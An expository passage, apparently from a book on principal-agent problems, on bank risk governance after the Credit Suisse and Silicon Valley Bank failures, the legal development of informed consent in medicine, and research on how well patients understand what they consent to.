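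A cautious bank might both avoid risk and respect its risk officer, without either causing the other. Banking groups that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the following decade and did not catch up, which suggests that such attitudes last. To allow for this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each group with itself in other years, and the link remained. They could not fully rule out that a bank that becomes more cautious reduces its risks and strengthens its risk staff at the same time.

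They also found that groups with more finance experience on their boards tended to have weaker risk management. Expert directors may have thought they needed it less.

By 2008 every group in the sample had a risk officer, so having one could not alone distinguish the safer banks. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, therefore examined whom the risk officer reported to. They expected a chief executive who wanted growth to neglect warnings that the board might act on.

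After allowing for other differences, shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008 were about 24 percentage points higher at banks where the risk officer reported directly to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. These effects are very large, but they come from few banks. Of the 85 banks whose reporting lines were known, only seven had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues had no good way to test whether something else about those 13 banks explained their results.

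They also found that banks with a board risk committee had worse returns than banks without one unless the committee met often, by their estimates at least seven times a year. The committees in the sample met about four times a year on average. In the wider sample of 372 banks, those with more directors who had a background in banking or insurance had lower returns, as in the American study of expertise.

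### What the reforms required

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform of 2010, required large listed banking groups to have a board risk committee with at least one expert in risk management. The trade association RMA (2020) noted that the act does not define this expert, although an earlier law had led to a definition of financial experts for audit committees. In 2014 the Federal Reserve required the expert to have experience managing risk at a large firm. It also required the chief risk officers of the biggest groups to report to both the risk committee and the chief executive, an arrangement that Aebi and colleagues had not tested.

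Britain made senior bank managers individually answerable in March 2016. Each now needs the regulators' approval and a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can fine the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not obtained enough assurance that the system's supplier was ready.

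This approach suits a principal who cannot follow the work, because the regulator needs to judge only whether the manager asked sensible questions and checked the answers. It also raises the penalty *F* for an individual, whereas a fine on a bank falls mostly on its shareholders.

There is some evidence that better procedures helped. Gontarek and Belghitar's *Risk governance* (2018) found that American banking groups performed better and had a lower risk of extreme losses if their boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept. But no banking crisis seriously tested the reforms until March 2023.

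### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse's board was short of bankers for part of the decade before the bank collapsed. Hau and colleagues quote the journalist Dirk Schütz on the 2015 appointments, which included the head of a drug company and a pioneer of self-driving cars. Two non-bankers then led the bank. Hau and colleagues see the collapse as a lesson in the value of competent boards.

The bank's worst trading loss supports that view less well. In March 2021 Archegos, an American family's investment firm, could not meet its obligations, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The bank had earned less than $20 million from Archegos in the previous year. Andreas Gottschling, who chaired the board's risk committee at the time, had been chief risk officer of Erste, an Austrian bank, and would have met any reform's standard for expertise.

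The board commissioned a review from the law firm Paul, Weiss, which reported in July 2021. The lawyers found that the bank's systems had detected the danger. Staff had recorded that Archegos repeatedly exceeded its risk limits, but they kept giving it more time. They also failed to tell the most senior executives and the board about the problem, so Gottschling could not apply his expertise to it.

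A second case shows how poor the information reaching the top could be. Credit Suisse had sold its clients $10 billion of funds managed with the financier Lex Greensill, whose company failed in the same month as Archegos. In February 2023 the Swiss regulator, FINMA, reported that the bank had passed FINMA's critical questions about the funds to Greensill and based its own answers on his. FINMA ordered the bank to document the responsibilities of about 600 senior employees, much as British law would have required for its top managers. Less than three weeks later, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse.

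FINMA had plenty of evidence. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site inspections and identified 382 points that the bank needed to correct, according to its own review, published in December 2023. FINMA could not fine banks, and it asked for that power and for a system that assigned responsibilities to named people. A year later, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry mainly blamed the bank's leaders, but also criticised FINMA for granting generous relief from capital rules.

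### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, failed on 10 March 2023 for a much simpler reason. It had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, just as the Bank of England's gilts did. By the end of 2022, the bonds it intended to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a gap nearly as large as its shareholders' equity. When customers learned the bank was selling other bonds at a loss, they withdrew $42 billion in a day. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the research site beSpacific, which summarized the inspector general's findings.

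The Federal Reserve's April review (2023) listed the board's and managers' failure to manage their risks first among four causes. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, when interest rates were rising fastest. After its own model showed that higher rates would hurt it, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which lowered the measured risk. The review also found that managers had not given the full board adequate information.

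Directors could have seen this danger without understanding derivatives. They could have asked each month what the bonds would fetch if the bank had to sell them. More expertise might have led someone to ask sooner, but the bank had a risk committee, and the Federal Reserve already held it to heightened standards because of its size.

Supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but, as at Credit Suisse, the bank faced few consequences for leaving them uncorrected. In May 2022 supervisors told the bank that its board's oversight was ineffective. When the bank failed, it had 31 safety warnings outstanding, three times the average for similar banks, according to regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The Federal Reserve's staff had been drafting a tougher agreement with the bank since August 2022 and had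 not finished it.

### The rules since 2025

American regulators have since moved away from policing governance in detail. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documents. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed raising the asset threshold for its detailed standards on boards and risk officers from $50 billion to $700 billion. That would exempt most of the banks now covered, including any the size of Silicon Valley Bank.

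Silicon Valley Bank's failure offers some support for the new approach to examinations, since the loss on its bonds was a better warning than any missing document. But the absence of a risk officer was also a warning, and examiners could see it before the losses grew. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended a balanced approach that considered both future risks and financial indicators. The Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026) reported in March that the Federal Reserve had hired an outside party to examine the failure again.

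In July 2025 the British government said it wanted to halve the burden of its rules on senior managers' personal responsibility, partly by requiring advance approval for fewer posts. The Swiss government, however, had confirmed plans a month earlier to introduce similar rules for its banks and to let FINMA, the financial regulator, impose fines.

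## How the law came to require informed consent

A competent adult can refuse medical treatment for any reason, even one the doctor thinks foolish. This is a stronger veto than most parliaments have over their central banks, but a patient who does not know the risks of a treatment may see no reason to refuse it. Over about a century, American and British judges worked out how much doctors must tell patients before treating them.

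### From permission to disclosure

Mary Schloendorff entered a charitable hospital in New York in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. Doctors found a lump. By her account, she let them examine her under ether but told them not to operate. A surgeon removed the tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, and she lost several fingers. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals wrote in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914) that a competent adult may decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. She still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that the surgeons were not the hospital's servants.

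Cardozo's rule protected a patient's right to refuse treatment but did not require the doctor to explain the treatment's risks. LSU Law, a health-law site at Louisiana State University, calls this "bare bones" consent.

American courts began to ask more of doctors in 1957. Martin Salgo, aged 55, had poor circulation in his legs, and doctors at Stanford's hospital injected dye into his aorta so that X-rays would show the blockage. He woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralysed. His doctors admitted they had not explained the risks. In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*, the California Court of Appeal said that a doctor must disclose the facts a patient needs for "an intelligent consent" and must not play down known dangers to get it. But the court also left doctors "a certain amount of discretion" in discussing risk, because fear could itself harm a patient, and did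 not explain how to reconcile that discretion with the duty to disclose. It overturned Salgo's $213,355 award because the trial judge had misdirected the jury on another point.

French courts had already spoken of "free and informed consent", according to Lytvynenko (2021). The doctrine developed slowly in America, through what the psychiatrist and law professor Jay Katz called judges' "groping efforts" (reprinted in Katz and Holder, in *Informed Consent*).

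Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI typist with back pain. In February 1959 a surgeon, William Spence, operated on his spine without telling him that about 1 per cent of such operations cause paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other operation. The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Nine years later he still needed crutches. Spence testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad practice, because it might deter patients from surgery they needed.

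Most American courts at the time would have asked whether other doctors usually disclosed the risk. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that test in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom on the matter, and feared that courts would mistake a habit of saying nothing for a custom. They required doctors to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant. Medical experts would still tell the jury how often paralysis occurred, but jurors could decide for themselves whether a patient would care. The jury at the retrial nevertheless found for Spence.

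### Britain keeps professional custom, then drops it

Amy Sidaway had an operation in 1974 to relieve pain in her neck and arms. The surgeon, working within three millimetres of her spinal cord, damaged it without negligence and left her partly paralysed. He had probably mentioned possible nerve damage but not the risk to the cord, which was below 1 per cent. He died before the trial, so nobody could ask him why. Sidaway's own expert agreed that a responsible body of neurosurgeons would not have told her more.

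Her case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, as *Sidaway v Bethlem Royal Hospital and the Maudesley Hospital Health Authority* (1985). All five judges rejected her claim, but for different reasons. Lord Diplock applied the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, under which doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. He thought an unrequested warning could only deter patients from treatment that was good for them, and that judges naturally wanted to know the risks because each was "a highly educated man of experience". Lord Bridge, with Lord Keith, would mostly have deferred to doctors but let a court overrule them if they failed to warn of an obvious danger, such as a 10 per cent risk of a stroke. Lord Templeman thought a general explanation had been enough to alert Sidaway, who could have asked for more. Only Lord Scarman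 preferred the American test, but he found that she had not proved the risk significant enough to meet it.

Diplock's rule let the agent's profession decide what the principal needed to know. The case of Nadine Montgomery, who gave birth in Scotland in 1999, showed the rule's weakness. She was diabetic and just over five feet tall, and had a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during delivery. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her about this risk. McLellan thought the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small. She also believed that if she told mothers about such dangers, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in their interest. The baby's shoulders stuck, and he was short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes. He suffered cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm.

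Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, and her mother and sister were family doctors. She had told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. But the Scottish courts held that McLellan did not have to volunteer the risk because Montgomery had not asked about specific dangers. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court called this illogical, since patients' ignorance "disqualifies them from obtaining the information they desire". McLellan would have agreed to a caesarean if Montgomery had asked for one, so Montgomery had a real veto but did not know that she had a reason to use it. She could easily have understood the missing fact, which makes this a case of information asymmetry rather than incomprehension.

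The UK Supreme Court abandoned the Bolam test for warnings about risk. A doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The second part of this definition came from an Australian case about a woman, already blind in one eye, whose surgeon had not warned her of a danger to the other. Doctors may still withhold information about a risk if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not to prevent a choice they consider unwise. *A reasonable patient* (Gilmartin, 2015) puts the award in the UK case at £5.25 million.

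### Who chooses the alternatives

The 2015 ruling also required doctors to mention reasonable alternative treatments, but it did not settle who decides what is reasonable. The UK Supreme Court answered that question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). The case concerned a man who had twice gone into hospital with chest pains and later died. His cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with him because she did not think them appropriate. The court held that the Bolam test still applies to deciding which treatments are reasonable.

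The judges gave the example of a doctor who knows of ten possible treatments and considers four of them reasonable, a judgment that responsible professional opinion supports. The doctor must describe those four but need not mention the other six. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains that a doctor may not offer only the treatment he or she prefers.

This division of labour is sensible in one respect, because a patient can weigh a risk of paralysis against years of back pain but usually cannot judge whether a drug suits a heart condition. However, the patient never hears about the six excluded treatments, so may not think to ask another doctor about them.

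### What a patient must prove

To win an informed consent case, a patient must show that the doctor failed to disclose a material risk, that the risk caused harm, and that disclosure would have led to a different decision.

The last requirement is awkward because an injured patient will naturally claim that a warning would have changed their decision. To protect doctors from the patient's "hindsight and bitterness", the D.C. Circuit asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. A patient who would have refused because of unusual values can therefore lose, even though the law lets patients refuse for any reason. British courts ask what the actual patient would have done. The trial judge did not believe Montgomery on this point, but she won largely because McLellan herself testified that Montgomery would have asked for a caesarean. According to the UK Supreme Court,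 the family in the chest-pain case would have lost even if they had proved negligence, because the lower courts found no proof that negligence caused the death. In 2004 the House of Lords had relaxed the requirement, by three votes to two, for a woman who might have had the same operation later even if warned.

Under these rules, most failures to disclose a risk go unpunished. Suppose a surgeon hides a 1 per cent risk of paralysis from 1,000 patients, 500 of whom would have refused the operation if they had known. The surgeon has taken the decision away from those 500. About ten of the 1,000 are paralysed, and about five of those ten would have refused. Even a court that never made a mistake could compensate only those five, or 1 in 100 of the patients who would have refused. In the deterrence inequality, damages must be very large to make up for such a low chance of having to pay them.

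### Disclosure is not understanding

The D.C. Circuit said in a footnote that neither the patient nor the doctor has to prove whether the patient understood. A doctor who makes a reasonable effort to explain has done enough, even if the patient "may not fully grasp it". The judges were confident that all but exceptional patients would at least roughly follow a plain explanation, but later studies of comprehension give reason to doubt this.

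The UK Supreme Court went further in 2015, saying that the conversation should help the patient understand, and that doctors do not achieve this by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or routinely demanding a signature. But the duty is still one of reasonable care, so a court looks mainly at what the doctor said and how clearly. This makes practical sense because a doctor cannot control whether a frightened patient listens. Years later, a court can also seldom establish what the patient understood, and in Sidaway's case it could barely establish what the surgeon had said.

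### Nuremberg and Tuskegee

Rules for medical research have been more explicit about the need for understanding. In August 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted 16 of 23 defendants, most of them doctors, in a trial over Nazi medical crimes that included experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. Its judgment set out ten conditions for acceptable experiments, which became the Nuremberg Code. The first makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires subjects to have enough "knowledge and comprehension" to make an enlightened decision. It also gives anyone who runs an experiment a personal duty to check the quality of that consent. Other conditions apply even when the subject consents, such as the duty to stop an experiment that is likely to kill or disable the subject.

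Despite the Code, the US Public Health Service continued a study it had begun in 1932 around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors observed about 400 Black men with syphilis, and about 200 without it, to see what the untreated disease did. They told the men that they had "bad blood", presented painful spinal taps as free treatment, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. Peter Buxtun, an employee of the service, began objecting in 1966, but in 1969 a panel made up mostly of doctors advised continuing the study. It ended only after the Associated Press reported it in July 1972. The men could have understood that doctors were leaving a curable disease untreated, but the researchers deceived them.

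Congress responded in 1974 with a law that created a national commission on research ethics. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and suggested testing subjects' comprehension in some studies. Federal rules require researchers to use understandable language and, in most cases, to get an ethics committee's approval. The rules do not generally require comprehension tests, so a committee can approve a consent form that no subject has tried to read.

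### What consent is for

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two senses of informed consent in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally authorises a treatment with substantial understanding and without being controlled by others. The second is permission that satisfies the rules of a court or hospital. A patient who signs a form without reading it may satisfy the rules without giving autonomous authorisation. A thoughtful 15-year-old may autonomously authorise a treatment, but this isn't valid consent under the rules if the law requires a parent's signature. Faden and Beauchamp wanted to judge the rules by how well they produce autonomous authorisation.

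That standard may be too high for ordinary medicine. If surgeons could operate only when the patient substantially understood the operation, they would have to turn away many people who want it and would benefit. Faden and Beauchamp can reply that substantial understanding is much less than full understanding, but someone still has to decide how much understanding counts as substantial.

Katz doubted that legal rules would achieve much unless doctors learned to talk to patients. In *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* (1984), he argued that doctors had long expected trust without conversation, and that their silence hid medicine's uncertainty from themselves and their patients. McLellan's policy of not mentioning a common complication fits his account well. But some patients, especially very sick ones, would rather leave the decision to a doctor than discuss every doubt, and the UK Supreme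 Court allows them to decline the information. Katz's position partly survives this objection, because doctors have to talk to patients to find out which of them feel that way.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argued in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that a patient can consent to surgery without fully understanding it. It is normally wrong to cut someone open, and a patient who consents to surgery waives her protection against this for a particular purpose but keeps her other protections. She needs to know what she is waiving, and the surgeon must not deceive or coerce her. On this view, a principal can give a narrow permission without being able to follow the agent's work.

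But Canterbury knew that Spence would cut into his back. He did not know about the risk of paralysis, and an account of consent as a waiver still has to say which risks a patient must hear about. Manson and O'Neill can answer that doctors owe patients honest and relevant communication, however much the patients take in. Spence's misleading reassurance to Canterbury's mother clearly fails that standard. It is less clear what the standard requires of a doctor who says nothing about a remote risk, and a court would probably need something like the material-risk test to decide.

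In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure usually fails, whether the subject is a mortgage, a website's terms or an operation, because most people do not read disclosures, or cannot understand or use them. Lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the government little and looks like action. Each new warning seems reasonable on its own, but together they become unreadable. Simpler wording does not solve the problem, because it cannot make a complicated decision simple. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would rather people relied on good advice.

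The case against long consent forms is strong, but it is much weaker against a duty to mention one important fact, since McLellan testified that a single warning would have led any diabetic patient to ask for a caesarean. Good advice cannot fully replace disclosure, because Montgomery's adviser was the doctor who had decided not to warn her.

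## What patients understand of what they agree to

The judges in *Canterbury v. Spence* assumed that most patients could follow a plain explanation. Researchers have often tested this, usually by asking people who have signed a consent form what they agreed to. Most patients know why they are having a treatment, but fewer know what harm it might do or how likely it is to help. Many people who join a medical trial do not realise that their treatment will be chosen at random.

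A patient can understand a treatment in three ways. She can say what it is for, she has a rough idea of how likely it is to help or harm her, and she can compare it with the alternatives, including no treatment, in light of what she cares about. Researchers have measured patients' knowledge of purpose and odds far more often than their ability to weigh the options.

### Patients who had just signed

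In the best-known early study, published in 1980, Barrie Cassileth and colleagues gave 200 cancer patients a test within a day of their signing consent forms for chemotherapy, surgery or radiotherapy. Only 60 per cent understood the purpose and nature of the treatment, and 55 per cent could name even one major risk. Forty per cent had read the form carefully, and most thought it was meant to protect the doctor.

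Surgical patients have often understood no more. *Patient recall of postoperative protocols following hand surgery* cites a study of 200 people who had their gallbladders removed, of whom 69 per cent could not name any possible complication. *Knowledge and associated factors of patients toward informed consent* covers 298 women who had obstetric or gynaecological surgery at an Ethiopian hospital in 2024. Of these women, 94 per cent knew the reason for the operation, but 45 per cent did not know its possible complications and 71 per cent did not know the risks of the anaesthetic. Only nine had read the consent form. Nearly two-thirds did not know their surgeon, so some may never have received an explanation.

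Bär, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of informed consent in routine clinical practice*, tested patients in Leipzig straight after a consultation about their anaesthetic. The consultations typically lasted a quarter of an hour. The patients had to state in their own words which kind of anaesthetic they would have, one of its risks, and any alternatives that had been discussed. Of the 366 whose answers the researchers could compare, 197 got at least one of these wrong. Those patients were older than the rest, with a median age of 62 against 49, and fewer of them had a degree. Their consultations were about as long as the others'.

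The anaesthetists could not tell which patients had understood. They believed that 95.3 per cent of the patients who answered everything correctly had followed the explanation, and that 94.4 per cent of the other patients had too. A doctor who cannot tell the two groups apart has no reason to explain again to the patients who need it.

### What patients expect of a stent

In stable angina, narrowed arteries cause chest pain, usually during exertion. A cardiologist can open a narrowed artery with a balloon and leave a stent, a small mesh tube, to hold it open. This procedure improves survival after a heart attack. But The Hospitalist's *PCI for stable angina* reports that in trials on patients with stable angina, it relieved pain, perhaps only temporarily, and did not prevent heart attacks or deaths.

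Rothberg and colleagues (2010), in *Patients' and cardiologists' perceptions of the benefits of percutaneous coronary intervention*, surveyed 153 patients at one American hospital who had agreed to an examination of their arteries and possibly a stent. Of these patients, 88 per cent believed that a stent would make a heart attack less likely, and according to NEJM's *Patients Still Overestimate Benefits of Elective PCI* (2010), 82 per cent expected it to reduce the risk of a fatal one. Almost three-quarters thought they would probably have a heart attack within five years without a stent. Of the 27 cardiologists also surveyed, 63 per cent knew that the benefit was limited to relieving symptoms.

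This was a small study in one place, but larger ones had similar results. *Refining a brief decision aid in stable CAD* describes interviews with 1,650 patients, of whom 83 per cent expected a stent to prolong their lives, although their own cardiologists did not. *Regional variation in coronary angiography rates* summarises another study, of 991 patients at ten American hospitals, in which understanding was poor overall but varied significantly between hospitals. That variation suggests that what doctors say affects how much patients understand, though the hospitals may also have treated different kinds of patient.

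Patients will not learn of the mistake from experience, because a patient who has no heart attack after getting a stent may well credit the stent. This makes the stent a credence good, like the unnecessary appendix operation. Patients also cannot rely on their cardiologists to refuse for them. Rothberg and colleagues described hypothetical cases to the cardiologists, and 43 per cent of those who saw no benefit from a stent in two of these cases said they would go ahead anyway. The remaining safeguard was the patient's refusal, but most patients' mistaken belief about stents gave them a strong reason not to refuse.

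### Chemotherapy that cannot cure

When lung or bowel cancer has spread to other organs, chemotherapy can prolong life by weeks or months and may ease symptoms, but it does not cure the disease. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,193 American patients who had chosen chemotherapy for such cancers. Four to seven months after diagnosis, interviewers telephoned the patients, or in some cases a relative. They asked how likely the patient had thought a cure from chemotherapy was after talking with the doctors, with answers ranging from "very likely" to "not at all likely".

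Weeks and colleagues counted only "not at all likely" as correct. By that standard, 69 per cent of the lung cancer patients and 81 per cent of the bowel cancer patients were wrong or did not know. Patients with more education were more accurate only when the researchers counted "very likely" as the sole wrong answer. The odds of a wrong answer were roughly three to four times as high for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients as for white patients, and differences in education and income did not explain the gap.

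The standard was strict, because a patient who thinks the chance of a cure is one in 500 might reasonably call it "a little likely". Surgeons can also cure a minority of patients whose bowel cancer has spread only to the liver, often with the help of chemotherapy, so a few of the "wrong" answers may have been right. *Patient expectations of benefit from systemic treatments for metastatic prostate cancer* gives a fuller breakdown for about 100 men whose cancer was incurable. Of these, 8 per cent thought a cure very likely, 13 per cent somewhat likely and 12 per cent a little likely, while 8 per cent did not know. Even if "a little likely" counted as correct, more than a quarter of the men would have been mistaken or unsure.

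The wording of the question also matters. Most of the smaller studies before 2012 asked whether the treatment was meant to cure the cancer or relieve its effects, and in most of them only a minority of patients chose cure. Weeks and colleagues asked how likely the treatment was to cure the cancer. A patient can know that the doctor's goal is to control the disease and still think the treatment might cure it. The setting may explain some of the difference too, because Weeks and colleagues surveyed patients across the United States, whereas most of the earlier researchers had worked in specialist cancer centres.

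### People who join trials

A randomised trial assigns participants by chance to get either a new treatment or, for comparison, the standard treatment or a placebo (a dummy treatment). *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of what participants understood. The studies covered 135 groups of people, mostly adult patients but also parents who had consented for their children.

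| What participants had to understand | Share who did | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 76% | 71–80% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 75% | 68–81% |
| The possible benefits | 74% | 65–81% |
| The purpose of the study | 70% | 64–75% |
| The possible risks and side effects | 67% | 57–75% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64% | 54–73% |
| At least one risk, which they had to name | 55% | 43–65% |
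| Placebo | 53% | 38–68% |
| Randomisation | 52% | 41–63% |

About a quarter of participants did not know that they could leave. Participants in poorer countries were less likely to understand this, or that they could have refused at the start. Tam and colleagues suggest that some of them may have feared their doctor's disapproval. If so, they may have understood the rule but doubted that it would protect them. Critically ill participants were less likely to be able to name a risk, and those with less schooling were less likely to understand randomisation.

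Participants' understanding had not improved in 30 years. Tam and colleagues offer several possible reasons: participants may already understand as much as they are going to, trials may have become more complicated, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the data may be too sparse to show an improvement.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed only 14 studies, because they required each study to have a published questionnaire that tested patients' knowledge rather than asking whether they felt informed. The share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10 to 96 per cent across the studies. In Mali, 85 per cent of urban participants in a malaria vaccine trial knew that taking part was voluntary, but only 21 per cent of rural participants did.

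Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority of patients understood randomisation, placebos and risks. But their table shows that about half or more of the participants understood randomisation in six of the eight studies that tested it. They also argue that patients probably understand ordinary treatment less well than trials, because researchers take more trouble over explanations. That is plausible, but ordinary patients do not have to understand randomisation or placebos, which are the hardest parts of a trial to grasp.

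Both reviews also misreport an earlier one, Falagas and colleagues (2009), as finding that about half of patients understood what they had agreed to. Falagas and colleagues counted the studies that found adequate understanding, such as 7 of the 16 that covered withdrawal. These counts do not show what share of the patients understood.

### The therapeutic misconception

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, with Loren Roth and Charles Lidz, noticed in the early 1980s that many psychiatric patients in trials thought their doctors were choosing treatments for them individually, as they would in ordinary care. They called this the therapeutic misconception. According to *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, trials differ from ordinary care in that researchers may assign treatments at random, hide the assignment from doctor and patient, restrict doses and additional medicines, and take tissue samples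 that the patient's own care does not require.

*False hopes and best data* (Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues, 1987) describes interviews with 88 psychiatric patients soon after they had heard about a study. Of the 80 who could be assessed on this point, 55 had no idea how the researchers would assign treatments, and 32 said that their own medical needs would decide it.

Later work found the same problem outside psychiatry. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed 155 people in 40 trials for *Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials* (2004). Nearly a quarter could name no risk or disadvantage of taking part. Many mentioned side effects of the experimental treatment, but only about one in seven mentioned a disadvantage of the research design, such as the chance of getting a placebo. Participants who mentioned only side effects knew that a drug might harm them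 but had not considered that the trial might prevent their doctor from adjusting their treatment.

Doctors sometimes share their patients' confusion about clinical trials. CancerNetwork's *simplified forms can reduce anxiety and increase patient satisfaction* describes a questionnaire that Steven Joffe and colleagues sent to 287 cancer patients within two weeks of their agreeing to join a trial. About 70 per cent of those who replied did not recognise that the treatment was unproven. About 75 per cent knew that the main reason for trials is to benefit future patients, but only 28 of the 61 doctors and other staff who answered the same question knew this.

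Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007) complained in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* that after 25 years researchers still had no consistent definition of the therapeutic misconception, which made it hard to say how common it was or whether anything reduced it. They proposed limiting the term to people who do not understand that the defining purpose of research is to produce general knowledge. Under that definition, a participant who knows this and still hopes to benefit does not have the misconception.

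The bioethicists Sam Horng and Christine Grady had already distinguished the therapeutic misconception from what they called therapeutic misestimation, in which a participant understands what a trial is but greatly overestimates the likely benefit or underestimates the risk. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* reports their view that the misconception is always an ethical problem, while the seriousness of a misestimation depends on its size and the patient's circumstances.

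The misconception probably does not always matter to the decision. Suppose experts do not know which of two treatments is better, and the trial gives each in the same way as ordinary care would. A participant who thinks a doctor chose between them is mistaken about the procedure but loses little by it. The mistake is far more harmful if a good treatment already exists and the trial gives half its participants a placebo instead.

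### What the scores leave out

Most of these studies are partly tests of memory. A patient may carefully consider a 1 per cent risk of nerve damage, accept it and forget the number within a month. She gave informed consent but will fail the test. Another patient may repeat "nerve damage" correctly the next morning without realising that it could mean never walking again. The timing of the test varied widely in the studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, with some participants answering before they had signed and others up to five years afterwards.

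The form of the question can change the result as much as the patient's knowledge does. Tam and colleagues found lower scores on several topics, including the purpose of the study and the freedom to withdraw, when participants had to answer in their own words. People can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. If a share *k* of participants know the answer and the rest guess, the share who answer correctly is

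*k* + ½(1 − *k*)

If a question has two possible answers and patients who don't know the answer guess at random, a score of 76 per cent correct means that only 52 per cent know it. With four possible answers, the same score would mean that 68 per cent know. Tam and colleagues combined questions of both kinds, so some of their percentages are probably too high.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as understanding. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, examined 148 studies and found that "understanding" could mean recall, knowledge, perception or even satisfaction. Only three of the tests had strong evidence that they were reliable and measured what they claimed to. Researchers used Joffe's questionnaire most often, perhaps because it takes only about seven minutes, although the evidence for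 it was weaker. One of the three better-supported tests takes nearly an hour to apply to a recorded conversation, and the developers of another had tried it only on videos of actors.

There is also no agreed pass mark. Patients in Romania averaged 6.81 out of 8 on a test by Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, but even a patient with seven correct answers could have missed the one fact that would have changed her mind about consenting.

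Asking patients whether they understood is easier than testing them, but much less informative. In an Argentine study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe, 51 per cent of trial participants rated their own knowledge as high, but only 14 per cent did well on the test. Patients in *Video‐Assisted Versus Conventional Surgical Informed Consent in Visceral Surgery*, a trial published in September 2026, rated their understanding close to the maximum whichever explanation they received, so their ratings could hardly have shown which explanation was better. Satisfaction is also a poor measure. In *Evaluating patient and caregiver satisfaction on the informed consent for surgery* (2025), 86 per cent of patients were satisfied with the process, although 32 per cent said nobody had told them about possible complications.

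Most studies also leave out people who refused. In the American chemotherapy study, 94 per cent of the patients who had discussed the treatment with a doctor accepted it, and the researchers analysed only those who accepted. About 74 per cent of them did not answer correctly about a cure. Even if all 81 patients who declined had understood perfectly, the figure for the whole group would still have been 69 per cent. But where many people refuse, a survey of those who agreed could be very misleading. It would also miss patients who turned down a good treatment because they overestimated its dangers.

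### Hope, and preferring not to know

Some patients who give a wrong answer may know the right one. A person with incurable cancer may tell a stranger on the telephone that a cure is likely because saying anything else is unbearable or seems disloyal to the doctors. Weeks and colleagues tried to reduce this by using trained interviewers and promising not to pass on the answers, but they accepted that a more skilful conversation might have revealed greater awareness.

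Other patients hear the truth and do not accept it. Weeks and colleagues cite several studies showing that cancer doctors usually do tell patients when a disease is incurable. In a Dutch study of lung cancer clinics, doctors and patients moved quickly from the prognosis to the treatment schedule, and discussing dates and doses encouraged false optimism. *Accuracy of curability expectations in patients with gastrointestinal cancers* suggests that unrealistic expectations may come from poor communication, a choice not to believe, or optimism as a way of coping. Patients whose first course of chemotherapy had ended were not significantly more realistic than the others.

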